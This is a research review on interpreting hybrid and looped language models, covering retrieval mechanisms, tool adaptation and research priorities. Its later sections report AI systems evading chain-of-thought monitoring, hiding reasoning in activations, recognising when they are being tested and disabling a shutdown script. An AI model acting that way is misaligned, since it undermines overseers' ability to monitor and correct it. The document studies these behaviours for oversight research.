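Hybrids trained from scratch seem to divide the work this way. Zamba2-7B has six Mamba-2 layers for every attention layer. Bick and colleagues disabled nine of its attention heads at the last token of the prompt, where aggregation happens. Its MMLU score fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while its average on knowledge tests stayed at 70%.

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, removed attention more thoroughly. They tested whether three hybrid models, two of Google's RecurrentGemma models and the 51-billion-parameter Jamba-Mini-1.6, could find a fact hidden in a long text. When they set the output of every attention head to zero, all three failed completely. Repeating the text and the question, which helps purely recurrent models, did not restore retrieval.

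Jamba needed only a few of its attention heads. When Michalak and Abreu kept the 15% of heads with the most concentrated attention, the model still retrieved almost perfectly and lost six points on MMLU, compared with about 42 points without any attention. They report that an earlier study by Zani, Michalak and Abreu (2025) also found that RecurrentGemma-2B fails without attention. The earlier study estimated that about two heads per layer were needed. Michalak and Abreu estimate about one, and attribute the difference to better prompts and scoring. The two studies share two authors and a method, so they don't independently confirm each other.

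The heads have to attend to the hidden fact. Blocking attention to it while RecurrentGemma-2B wrote its answer lowered accuracy from 50.3% to 3.7%. Letting the heads attend only to that fact raised accuracy to 85.7%.

Michalak and Abreu conclude that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention, but their results show only that these models can't retrieve without it. The recurrent layers might still contribute to retrieval when attention is present. Setting outputs to zero also puts a model into a state that it never reaches on its own, and later layers may fail for that reason alone. Finding out what the recurrent layers contribute requires an experiment that leaves the model intact and changes only the information passing through it.

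### The ball, Alice and the garden

Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) designed such an experiment in *The Key Handoff*, using questions that require two retrievals. Given "the ball belongs to Alice" and "Alice is in the garden", a model asked where the ball is has to find Alice first and then use her name as a key to find the garden. The question never mentions Alice, so the model has to compute this key itself.

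The experiment copies a vector from one story, the donor, into another, the recipient. In the donor, the ball belongs to Alice, and the fact in row 14 places her in the office. The recipient asks about a pen instead. It places Alice in the garden, Bob in the kitchen and Carol in the hall, and the fact about Bob is in row 14. The researchers take the stream at the donor's last token, at the input to some layer, put it in the same place in the recipient and let the model finish. The answer depends on what the vector carried:

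| Content of the copied vector | Answer it should favour |
|---|---|
| The donor's finished answer | Office |
| The key "Alice" | Garden |
| A pointer to row 14 | Kitchen |
| Nothing relevant | None of these over the hall |

Write Δ for the change in an answer's logit caused by the copied vector. Kale and colleagues subtract the change for the hall, which none of the three explanations predicts, to remove effects that raise or lower every place:

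key effect = Δ(garden) − Δ(hall)

answer effect = Δ(office) − Δ(hall)

Suppose copying the vector just before some layer raises the logits of garden, office and hall by 3.0, 0.6 and 0.5. The key effect is 2.5 and the answer effect is 0.1, so the vector mainly carries the key. If copying it just after the layer raises them by 0.4, 4.5 and 0.5, the key effect is −0.1 and the answer effect is 4.0, so this layer must have used the key to find the answer.

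These numbers are invented, but they resemble the pattern in Nemotron-H, an Nvidia hybrid with 52 layers. Of those layers, 28 are token mixers, and only four of the token mixers use attention. The key effect grew up to the input of the last attention layer, then collapsed across that layer while the answer effect jumped. The researchers' main task uses arbitrary keys and numbers instead of people and places. When they added up all the layer-to-layer increases in the answer effect on that task, attention accounted for 95% of the total, although it makes up 14% of the token mixers.

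In all twelve models tested, including ordinary transformers, the largest conversion from key to answer happened in a layer with attention. In the hybrids that alternate attention and recurrent layers, the recurrent layers accounted for at most an eighth of the conversion. Eight heads in Nemotron-H's last attention layer reproduced nearly all of the key effect. When Kale and colleagues moved Alice to another place in the recipient, the favoured answer moved with her, so the heads looked up the recipient's facts rather than repeating the donor's answer.

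In all twelve models, a linear probe could still read the key from the stream after the layer that used it. But Nemotron-H had no remaining attention layer that could use the key, so a researcher with only the probe would have wrongly concluded that it was still important.

### Recurrent layers supply the query

The recurrent layers also contribute to this process by carrying the key forward to the attention layer that uses it. Kale and colleagues took two donor runs that differed only in the key, Alice or Bob, and replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers in the Alice run with those from the Bob run. In all four hybrids tested, this weakened the lookup for Alice and partly redirected it to Bob. A single recurrent layer accounted for most of the effect in Granite-H, a hybrid from IBM, while several layers shared it in Nemotron-H.

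Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, studied the same division of labour with a simpler task. The model reads a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and must give the value for one key. Removing the first linear-attention layer, which is recurrent, reduced accuracy to at most 0.05, even though every softmax attention layer was still in place.

Further tests by Zeng and colleagues suggest that retrieval doesn't depend on memory in the first three recurrent layers of Qwen3.5-9B. When they replaced these layers with a linear function that has no memory and processes each token separately, accuracy returned to 1.00. For retrieval, the layers only have to put each token into a form that later layers can use. Removing their token mixers also raised the model's perplexity on ordinary text, a measure of prediction error, from 10.6 to 1,059, so an early layer can be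 essential to a task without doing anything specific to it. Similarly, *Hymba* (2024) reported that removing the recurrent head in the first layer of a small hybrid reduced accuracy to the level of guessing.

Better evidence comes from the three recurrent layers just before the attention layer that does the lookup. Zeng and colleagues ran Qwen3.5-9B on pairs of prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the output of these layers at the last token from the first prompt to the second. The model then answered the first prompt's question in 97 to 99% of cases, depending on the format. Copying only the recurrent states worked equally well, while copying the residual stream entering the layers had no effect. So the states hold the word the question asks about, and the recurrent layers turn it into the query for attention.

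Looking only at the model's answers after removing these three layers would have hidden their role, because the model still answered every question correctly. But the next attention layer put only 6% of its attention on the right entry, down from 83%. Later attention layers made up for the loss, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

These recurrent layers can even work in another architecture. Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, and IBM's Granite 4.0 uses Mamba-2. Zeng and colleagues moved the query-building layers from one model family to the other, using linear maps to connect them and leaving the weights unchanged.

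| Layers moved from | Into | Own layers removed | Replaced by a linear map | Replaced by the other model's layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Granite 4.0 1B | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.92 |
| Granite 4.0 1B | Qwen3.5-0.8B | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.95 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Granite 4.0 7B | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.94 |
| Granite 4.0 7B | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.46 |

(The columns on the right give accuracy. For the last row, the researchers cut Qwen3.5-9B off after the first attention layer that does the lookup, where its normal accuracy is 0.75.)

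The first three transfers worked well, and the controls show that a linear map alone could not have produced the results. The fourth recovered little, perhaps because Granite 4.0 7B splits the computation between two groups of recurrent layers separated by an attention layer. These results are the strongest evidence so far that different recurrent mixers share an algorithm, though the task is very simple.

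The arrangement also changes with size. In the four Qwen3.5 models with up to 9 billion parameters, one group of recurrent layers controlled every attention layer that did the lookup. In the 27-billion-parameter model, five groups controlled different attention layers, and removing all five left accuracy at 1.00. In a 35-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts version, removing three such groups lowered accuracy to 0.34. A finding about which components matter in one model may therefore not hold for another in the same family, even when both have the same ratio of recurrent to attention layers.

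### Retrieval after the last attention layer

In some hybrids, recurrent layers do more than prepare the query. The hybrids that Kale and colleagues studied have two to eight recurrent layers after the last attention layer. If these layers look anything up, they have to use their own states.

To test this, the researchers replaced only the recurrent states in these final layers, leaving the question, the tokens and the incoming stream unchanged. The new states came from two versions of a second story, about someone else's cup. One version put Alice in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and the other swapped their locations. If the final layers look up Alice in their states, the swap should make "kitchen" a more likely answer to the original question about the ball.

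It did so in four of seven hybrids. In Nemotron-H, the ratio between the probabilities of "kitchen" and "garden" rose in all 200 stories, by a factor of 2.7 on average. Exchanging two places that the question didn't depend on changed it by a factor of only 1.06. The other three models showed smaller effects. When the researchers changed the order of the facts, the answer followed Alice rather than the row, so the layers find the fact by its key, as attention does.

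The effect is real but rarely changes the model's first choice. If "garden" was 50 times as likely as "kitchen", dividing that ratio by 2.7 still leaves it about 19 times as likely. The attention layers have usually determined the answer before the final recurrent layers run. When Kale and colleagues skipped the last attention layer's contribution at the final token, the exchange changed the model's first choice in 22% of stories for Nemotron-H, but in only 1.4 to 11% for the other three models.

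This result contradicts the claim that only attention retrieves, but it is compatible with the experiments behind that claim. Michalak and Abreu removed attention from the whole model, so the recurrent layers may never have received a usable key. Kale and colleagues kept the earlier attention layers. They found no such retrieval in some hybrids, including RecurrentGemma-9B, which Michalak and Abreu had also used. RecurrentGemma's recurrent state is a single vector instead of a matrix, so a query can't look up one of several stored values.

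Nobody knows what determines whether a hybrid retrieves this way. Nvidia's Nano-12B-v2 has a suitable state but showed no sign of this retrieval. Nano-9B-v2, a smaller model that Nvidia made from the 12B model, did show it. Nemotron-H retrieved places but not numbers. Neither the architecture nor the training data is enough to predict the result, so researchers have to test each model.

### What else the recurrent state controls

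Attention has its clearest advantage in retrieval, so studying only retrieval makes the recurrent layers seem secondary to attention. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) also tested whether a model follows instructions about how to answer. They ran Qwen3.5-4B and Falcon-H1-3B on a text, deleted either the attention layers' stored keys and values or the recurrent state, and then asked a question.

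| What the model kept | Retrieving stored items | Answering in the requested language |
|---|---|---|
| Keys and values only | 64–98% of normal accuracy | about 1% |
| Recurrent state only | 0% | 70–80% of normal accuracy |

A model that kept only its keys and values could still identify French as the language the instruction requested, but it continued to answer in English. Personas followed the same pattern, with scores three to five times higher when the model kept only its recurrent state than when it kept only its keys and values.

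Afendulev and colleagues acknowledge that deleting half of a model's memory creates an unnatural situation, so they combined the keys and values from one text with the recurrent state from another. Each text had its own dictionary and asked for a different language. In at least 99% of cases, the model gave the value from the first text's dictionary in the language requested by the second text. Since both halves came from normal runs, damage to the model is a much less likely explanation. The result fits the experiment in which Paulo and colleagues made RWKV tell a story in French by changing its recurrent state once.

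The recurrent state contained some information about individual words, but not enough to identify them. After a list with "bed", "pillow" and "dream", models with only the recurrent state often wrongly identified "sleep" as a listed word. They also tended to accept "sunlight" after a list with "sunflower" and "moonlight". With only the keys and values, they rejected both. A probe could therefore correctly detect the topic of sleep in a recurrent state without showing that the word "sleep" had appeared.

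*Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports a similar division in Qwen3.5 on more natural text. Removing attention hurt the model's ability to answer questions about a passage more than removing the recurrent layers did, while removing the recurrent layers did more harm to its predictions of text from books. The paper cites two earlier studies in which removing the recurrent layers also did more harm to general prediction.

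### What transformer research would have predicted

A researcher who knew only the literature on transformers would have been mostly right in predicting the results on features. Transformers trained from different seeds learn similar features but place them in different neurons, and the same is true of a transformer and Mamba, at least for simple features. The researcher might not have predicted that a hybrid keeps the instruction to answer in French in a form that affects behaviour only through the recurrent state. Comparisons of the residual stream can't reveal this, and no study has yet matched the contents of recurrent states with those of keys and values.

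The researcher would also have predicted the broad outline of the algorithms. Attention and Mamba both link a key to its value and look it up later, and both gather the answer options before choosing between them. But the researcher would have been wrong about details that matter for experiments. Nothing in transformers suggests that Mamba would store a pair one token late or complete both steps in a single layer, and a researcher who patched only the positions known from transformers would have found nothing there.

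Predictions about components would have been the least reliable. *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality* (2024) classed only about 3 to 6% of attention heads in transformers as retrieval heads, which would have correctly suggested that a few heads perform most of the lookup in a hybrid. But someone who studied only those heads would have found where the answer comes from and missed how recurrent layers build the query that determines what the heads retrieve. They would also have missed the retrieval that some hybrids perform after their last attention layer.

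This favourable record for features and algorithms comes mainly from tasks already studied in transformers. Researchers test induction, recall from a list and multiple-choice answering first in other models because these are well understood in transformers, so they are less likely to find mechanisms that transformers lack. Most of the tasks also use artificial lists of facts, for which a model rarely needs anything more complicated than a lookup.

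The models in these experiments are also small by current standards, with at most around 50 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3. Zeng and colleagues saw the arrangement of components change between 9 and 27 billion parameters, so the features and algorithms found here are a better guide to models of K3's size than the specific layers that implement them.

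## Models that run the same layers repeatedly

Unlike a hybrid, a looped model can keep attention in every layer. But it runs some or all of its layers several times, so "layer 20" no longer identifies a single step of the computation. Some looped models also vary the number of passes, so a step that exists for one text may be missing for another.

### Huginn and Ouro

Huginn, a model with 3.5 billion parameters from Geiping and colleagues (2025), has only eight layers. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, describe how it processes a text:

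1. Two entry layers turn the token embeddings into vectors e.
2. The model draws a random starting state s₀ for every token.
3. A block R of four layers runs repeatedly. Each pass combines e with the state from the pass before: sₙ = R(e, sₙ₋₁). Researchers call this repeated use of e input injection.
4. Two exit layers turn the final state into a prediction.

By the formula in *LoopCD* (2026), Huginn runs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers when it makes 32 passes.

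The two Ouro models loop their whole stack. They have no entry layers, exit layers or input injection, so each pass continues from the result of the previous one. A small extra component, the halting gate, learns when to stop. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) gives the loss for the first stage of training:

L = Σₙ p(n) Lₙ − β H(p)

p(n) is the gate's probability of stopping after pass n, and Lₙ is the prediction loss if the model stops there. H is the entropy of these probabilities, and including it discourages the gate from always choosing the same pass. The full loss trains Ouro to produce a usable prediction after every pass, so the end of each pass should be a good place to read that prediction.

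| Model | Layers before the loop | Layers in the loop | Passes | Layers after the loop | Layers run per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn 3.5B | 2 | 4 | 32 | 2 | 132 |
| Ouro 1.4B | 0 | 24 | 4 | 0 | 96 |
| Ouro 2.6B | 0 | 48 | 4 | 0 | 192 |
| Nanbeige4.2-3B | 0 | 22 | 2 | 0 | 44 |

*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025), which introduced Ouro, reports that the two Ouro models match others with up to 12 billion parameters. The developers made this comparison themselves, and it doesn't isolate the effect of looping because it compares finished models.

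Huginn's 32 passes are unusual. Raschka reports that Nanbeige's developers gained almost nothing from more than two passes, while training became much slower. Larger looped models also use two passes. The post *How concerned should we be about Astra’s recurrent architecture?* mentions Loopie, which has 20 billion parameters. Inc. Russia reports that Z.ai's new flagship, GLM-5.4, runs 28 layers of its base model, GLM-5, twice.

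### Reading a model between passes

Lu and colleagues tried to follow Huginn's progress on 100 short arithmetic questions, using 16 passes through the loop. They decoded the state after every layer with the logit lens and with what they call the coda lens, which runs the state through the two exit layers before the output step. The table shows some of the top tokens for the loop's first and last layers.

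| State after | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First layer of the loop | "5", "3", "1" | "answer", "answers", "clarification" |
| Fourth layer of the loop | "inc", "unity", "friendships" | "6", "5", "1" |

With the coda lens, nearly all of the top five tokens after the fourth layer could begin a number, but almost none after the first two layers could. One likely reason is that the exit layers receive only the fourth layer's output during training. The logit lens works after the first two layers but fails after the fourth, so a researcher who used it on the fourth layer alone would have concluded that Huginn's state is unreadable between passes.

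Lu and colleagues also asked whether Huginn works through a problem in steps without writing them down. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) had argued that looped models can in principle simulate a chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before answering. If Huginn did this for 2 × 3 + 1, the intermediate result 6 should become a leading candidate in an early pass and the answer 7 in a later one. On 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly, the intermediate result and the final answer rose together in the first few passes, with the final answer ahead. Around the sixth pass, the intermediate result overtook the final answer in most cases, and Lu and colleagues could not explain why.

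This is weak evidence against hidden steps. Huginn answered only 19% of such questions correctly, so there may have been few steps to find, and a lens misses any intermediate result that the model doesn't store in a form close to a token. But Huginn's scores on school mathematics also suggest that it does little hidden reasoning. Without written reasoning, its accuracy rose from 3.1% with 4 passes to 4.9% with 32 and then stopped rising. With written reasoning, its accuracy was 24.9% under strict scoring.

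### What stays the same from pass to pass

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026) compared four looped models: Huginn, Ouro 1.4B, Parcae, and a Llama model converted to a looped one after training. On 256 mathematics problems, they measured how far the residual stream after each layer was from its value in the 128th pass. This distance quickly became small in every model except Ouro, whose states kept drifting. In the other three, each layer in the loop approached its own fixed point, and further passes repeated nearly the same cycle of states.

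A simplified version of the loop shows where the difference comes from. Leave out the attention and MLP computations, and let a single number x stand for the state:

xₙ = ρ xₙ₋₁ + b

The constant b stands for the injected input, and ρ sets how much of the old state survives a pass. Start from 0 with b = 3:

| Pass | ρ = 0.25 | ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3.75 | 6 |
| 3 | 3.94 | 9 |
| 4 | 3.98 | 12 |

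With ρ = 0.25 the state settles at 4, and with ρ = 1 it grows without limit. Blayney and colleagues tested this by training small Parcae-style models with fixed values of ρ, using an average of 8 passes and at most 16, then running them for up to 128. Prediction quality and attention behaviour remained stable at ρ = 0.25. At ρ = 1, the stream kept growing, predictions got worse beyond the trained range, and the layers' attention behaviour drifted. The controlled design makes these results convincing for models of this size (140 million parameters).

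Over eight passes, a layer's attention pattern also resembled its own pattern in other passes more than it resembled other layers' patterns, even in Ouro. Blayney and colleagues prove that patterns must repeat as the stream settles, because a pattern changes by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input. They averaged their measurements over heads, though, so individual heads might still behave differently in different passes.

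Some knowledge about ordinary transformers also carries over. Blayney and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention, which changes in a characteristic pattern from a transformer's first layer to its last. The pattern over one pass through Ouro resembled that of a whole Llama model, and the pattern over one pass through Parcae resembled that of a version of Parcae trained with a single pass. Huginn's pattern matched no known transformer's, which they attribute to how Huginn normalises the residual stream at every layer.

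### Adapting the tools

| Tool | What changes in a looped model |
|---|---|
| Activation patching, attention patterns, logit lens | The researcher must specify the pass as well as the layer |
| Linear probes, steering, sparse dictionaries | They may need retraining or new settings for each pass |
| Tuned lens, attribution graphs | Their usual form assumes a fixed sequence of layers |
| Head analysis from weights | The matrices stay the same, but more heads can feed one another |
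| Editing a weight matrix | The edit takes effect in every pass |

Activation patching needs only the extra index, but its results can be misleading in a loop that settles. In the simplified loop with ρ = 0.25, the effect of a patch that changes the state by 1 shrinks to 0.004 after four passes. A patch in an early pass may have no effect on the answer, even if the patched value normally matters, because the injected input restores the original value. Patching e as well, or patching the same layer in every pass, avoids this.

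Steering has the reverse problem. Adding 1 to the state in every pass shifts it by at most 1.33 if ρ is 0.25, but by 8 after eight passes if ρ is 1. A steering strength that works with few passes can therefore be far too large with many.

Blayney and colleagues trained separate linear probes for each layer and pass to pick the right answer to science questions. The probes did best in the middle layers of a pass, and in Huginn they improved over about the first ten passes. These results leave open whether a probe trained on one pass works on another. Once the stream has settled it should, because for a probe w

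|w·hₙ − w·hₙ₋₁| ≤ ‖w‖ ‖hₙ − hₙ₋₁‖

and the right-hand side becomes small. The argument doesn't cover early passes, or a model like Ouro. When Blayney and colleagues applied the logit lens to Ouro, the first layers of each later pass moved the stream away from the next-token prediction and the last layers moved it back, so a tool fitted at the end of a pass may fail in the middle of the next.

The work of building separate tools for each pass grows quickly with the number of passes. Ouro 1.4B needs 24 dictionaries if each layer gets one, and 96 if each layer gets one for every pass. For a model with two passes, the number only doubles. A tuned lens can also be trained either per layer or per layer and pass. According to *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), both the tuned lens and the logit lens suit designs that don't normalise the residual stream itself.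 Huginn and Ouro both normalise it.

The step between passes can make direct logit attribution misleading. In the converted Llama model, the linear part of this step shrinks old content to roughly half or less per pass, so only about 5% of a direct contribution would remain four passes later. The tool would attribute most of the output to the last passes even if the essential computation happened in earlier ones.

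Looping a model's layers creates more possible connections between attention heads to check. In an ordinary four-layer stack, a head can read only from heads in earlier layers, so there are six possible pairs of layers. If the four layers are looped, a head can also read from any layer in the previous pass, including its own, so there are 16. The two heads of an induction circuit could therefore be in the same layer.

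Interventions that treat layers as interchangeable are riskier. In *From Growing to Looping*, Kapl and colleagues (2026) found that swapping a single layer did considerably more damage to a fully looped model (four layers run six times) than to the other models they tested.

If a gate or router gives each token its own number of passes, a researcher also has to decide how to match passes across tokens. The second pass may be the last for one token and an early step for its neighbour, so averaging their second-pass activations would mix different stages of the computation.

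### Astra and Mythos

In early September 2026, the news outlet The Information reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses "recurrent depth", another name for looping. Kahn (2026) writes in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that the method covers only part of the architecture. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting confused, but Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* notes that he didn't deny it. Kahn also reports that Pachocki and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which strongly suggests that Astra loops some layers.

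The details remain unknown. Pachocki said only that the depth of the computation is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and promised to share more about the architecture later. The post on Astra's architecture guesses from this statement that the model makes three or four passes. Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* treats the looping as established but doesn't give the number of layers or passes.

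The evidence that Anthropic's Claude Mythos reuses layers is far weaker. OpenMythos is open-source code by Kai Gomez that implements a guess about the model's design. *Open Mythos RDT Reuses Layers for Deeper Reasoning* describes the code as running a block up to 16 times between entry and exit layers, with each pass combining the old state, the original input and a new computation. Parcae's update has the same form, so the code shows that such a model can be built, but it isn't evidence of what Anthropic built. Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı* relays a TechCrunch account of a report by The Information that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have discussed the technique. This account is third-hand, and companies discuss many techniques they never use.

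### Reasoning that leaves no text

Developers monitor reasoning models partly by reading their chains of thought. A model that does more computation before each token can leave more of its reasoning out of the chain of thought and only in its activations. Developers would then need interpretability tools to find the reasoning they could previously read.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra's reasoning has become harder to monitor and concludes that auditing has to go beyond the chain of thought. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra followed instructions to alter its reasoning text in 60.9% of cases for chains of about a thousand tokens, compared with 16.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Some successful simulated attacks contained no reasoning text at all. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the next version is even better at evading such monitoring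 in some tests.

Whether looping caused any of this is disputed. Raschka argues that a pass through a repeated layer hides no more than a pass through an additional ordinary layer. 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链* presents his longer case that stronger models make fewer mistakes and need less written reasoning. GPT-5.6 Luna uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results, and nobody calls Sol less interpretable for that reason. This plausibly explains the shorter chains, but not why Astra controls its chain so much better. GLM-5.4 provides slight evidence that looping has some effect. Z.ai says the model used 10 to 14% fewer reasoning tokens on several benchmarks because part of the computation moved into the loop. The model also had further training, which may account for some of the reduction.

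Doubling the depth may also matter. The post on Astra's architecture cites experiments in which 1.3 times as many layers doubled the length of the tasks a model could do without written reasoning. At that rate, a model with twice the layers could do tasks about six times as long. According to the post, however, the experiments had several confounders, and extra passes probably help less than extra layers.

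Critics worry most that the number of passes could be increased later. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, asks whether OpenAI could do this with little or no retraining. Such an increase could also affect activation monitoring, which OpenAI is investigating, according to Financial Express. Researchers might validate a probe at four passes when the deployed model runs eight. The probe would probably still work in a model whose states settle, as Huginn's do. But if the states drift, as Ouro's do, the probe would receive states unlike any in its training data, so researchers would have to validate it again whenever the number of passes changed.

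## Weighing general against specialised research

All interpretability work loses some value when models change, even work on general tools such as linear probes. To choose between general and specialised work, researchers have to estimate how much each is worth if models stay as they are, and how much of that value each would lose if models change.

### Expected value

Let p be the chance that leading models shift to an architecture that specialised tools don't fit. Let v be the value of a kind of work without a shift, and s the share of that value that survives one. The expected value is then

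(1 − p)v + psv = v(1 − p + ps)

Write v₁ and s₁ for general work, and v₂ and s₂ for specialised work. The two are equally good when

p = (v₂ − v₁) / (v₂(1 − s₂) − v₁(1 − s₁))

The numerator is the advantage of specialised work without a shift. The denominator is how much more value it loses in a shift.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so all the values are illustrative. Suppose general work has v₁ = 1 and s₁ = 0.9, and specialised work has v₂ = 1.5 because it can use everything researchers know about attention. The table gives the expected values if specialised work keeps 40% or 70% of its value after an architecture shift.

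| Chance of a shift | General work | Specialised, keeps 40% | Specialised, keeps 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 1.28 |
| 0.625 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1.22 |
| 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.05 |

If specialised work keeps 40% of its value after a shift, the two kinds of work have equal expected value when the probability of a shift is p = 0.5 / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.625. If it keeps 70%, it is worth more than general work at every p, because even after a shift it is worth 1.05, compared with 0.9 for general work. The threshold is 60%, where both kinds are worth 0.9 after a shift.

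The result depends just as much on v₂, the value of specialised work without a shift. If specialised work keeps 40% of its value after a shift but v₂ is only 1.2, the break-even point falls from 0.625 to 0.32. If v₂ is below 1, general work is worth more at every p. Two people who agree on the chance of a shift can therefore disagree about what to build if they estimate v₂ differently.

A single p also hides the difference between a mild shift and a drastic one. With several possible outcomes, the expected value becomes v Σ pₖsₖ, where pₖ is the chance of outcome k and sₖ is the share of value that survives it. Here is an example with invented numbers for the four outcomes discussed earlier:

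| Outcome | Chance | General work keeps | Specialised work keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention stays | 0.20 | 100% | 100% |
| Attention becomes sparse | 0.35 | 95% | 80% |
| Hybrids prevail | 0.40 | 90% | 60% |
| Attention disappears | 0.05 | 80% | 10% |

On average, general work keeps 93% of its value and specialised work keeps 72.5%. Specialised work is the better choice if it would be worth at least 1.29 times as much as general work if architectures do not change. If specialised work kept only 30% of its value in hybrids, it would have to be worth 1.54 times as much. The share it keeps in hybrids affects the result far more than the possibility that attention disappears, which is very unlikely in this example.

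### Dividing the effort

So far the model puts all effort into one kind of work. But researchers tend to take the most promising projects first, so each additional person on a topic usually adds less. A simple way to include this is to let value grow with the square root of effort, so that four times the effort gives twice the value. If a share x of the effort goes to general work, the total value is

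A√x + B√(1 − x)

where A and B are the expected values of general and specialised work from the formula above. The total is highest at

x = A² / (A² + B²)

If p = 0.25 and specialised work keeps 40% of its value, A is 0.975 and B is 1.275. The best split gives general work 37% of the effort, for a total of 1.61, compared with 1.28 if all effort goes to specialised work. If specialised work keeps 70% of its value, B is larger than A at every p, but the best split still gives general work between 31% of the effort (at p = 0) and 42% (at p = 1).

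The square root always favours a mixture because it makes the first bit of effort extremely productive. With a milder curve, a much less promising kind of work might deserve no effort. The formula also assumes that the values of the two kinds of work add up. A mixture is less attractive if both kinds would discover the same things, and more attractive if they help each other, as they did in parameter decomposition.

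A researcher's best choice depends on what others are doing. Suppose the best share for general work is 37% but it currently gets only 20%. The next researcher would add about 1.5 times as much value by joining general work as by joining specialised work, even though specialised work has the higher expected value overall.

### The case for general work

*Management of Substrate-Sensitive AI Capabilities* (MoSSAIC), a series of posts, makes the broadest argument against relying on a fixed architecture. The first three claims below come from the series. The fourth is an inference that turns its argument into a case for general tools.

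1. Mechanistic safety research assumes "fixity of structure", meaning that AI systems will stay similar enough for its techniques to remain relevant.
2. Their structure will probably change.
3. Moving a technique to a new structure takes skilled work, and researchers may not finish it in time.
4. General tools lose less in such a change, so researchers should prefer them.

Most individual studies assume a fixed architecture, and nearly all mechanistic research has dealt with convolutional image networks, BERT or GPT-style transformers. But the field can handle changes in architecture as long as researchers adapt their tools faster than developers replace their models.

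The claim that architectures will change is well supported, since many leading open models have already replaced some of their attention layers. MoSSAIC also considers more radical changes, such as agents that store part of their plans outside the model and AI systems that redesign themselves. If an agent keeps its goals in a file of notes, a probe on its activations might miss them. But this would hinder probes about as much as attention-head analysis, so it isn't a reason to prefer general tools. MoSSAIC's criticism applies to any work that relies on weights and activations, which includes most general tools.

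MoSSAIC illustrates how hard adaptation can be with the Game of Life, a grid of cells whose simple rules can in principle carry out any computation. Understanding how a program runs on this grid wouldn't help anyone debug the same program on an ordinary computer. The analogy probably overstates the problem for language models, since researchers who moved their tools from transformers to Mamba had to learn new details but didn't have to start again.

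History supports the claim that general tools lose less value when architectures change, though a new architecture can still complicate their use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, describes one such complication in mixture-of-experts models, where patching an activation can change which experts later layers select. The measured effect then combines the activation's direct effect with the effect of using different experts. Patching still works, but its results are harder to interpret, so 0.9 may be too high for the share of value that general work keeps.

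Another argument for general tools holds even if architectures don't change. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour. The measured rate was 0%, but the model had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic's researchers built a steering vector from one pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it to make the model less aware that it was being tested, and the rate rose to roughly 8%. Sparse autoencoders, on which the field had spent far more effort, did not outperform this vector.

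In another case, Nanda's team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. They read its chain of thought and found that conflicting instructions had confused it. When they made clear in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. Neither step required access to the model's activations or weights.

If general tools are already at least as useful as specialised ones, general work is the better choice at every value of p. Two cases can't establish that general tools are this useful, especially since Nanda and colleagues chose them to support simple methods. Both cases also involve controlling or explaining one specific behaviour, and explaining how a model performs a whole class of tasks may require more specialised tools.

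### The case for specialised work

Specialised work becomes more attractive if the most important period comes soon. To include time in the model, replace p with the share of a tool's useful life that falls after the shift:

p = (H − T) / (H − m)

Here m is the year the tool is ready, T is the year of the shift and H is the last year the work matters. If the tool takes two years to build, the shift comes in year five and the work matters until year ten, then p is 5/8 = 0.625, which is exactly the break-even point with the earlier numbers. If the work matters only until year five, the shift doesn't reduce the tool's value, and specialised work is worth more than general work by 1.5 to 1.

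Nanda and colleagues want their work to be useful within about ten years, and particularly value work that will be useful in two to five. They expect that if timelines are short, the first truly dangerous AI systems will probably resemble current language models. On that view, researchers lose little by designing tools specifically for current models.

But current models are no longer all standard transformers. A tool that needs attention in every layer is already a poor fit for Kimi K3 or Qwen3.5, so short timelines favour tools for today's hybrids over tools for the transformers of 2021. Short timelines also reduce the value of tools that take a long time to develop, whatever happens to the architecture. If the work matters only until year five, a tool that takes five years to build is worth nothing.

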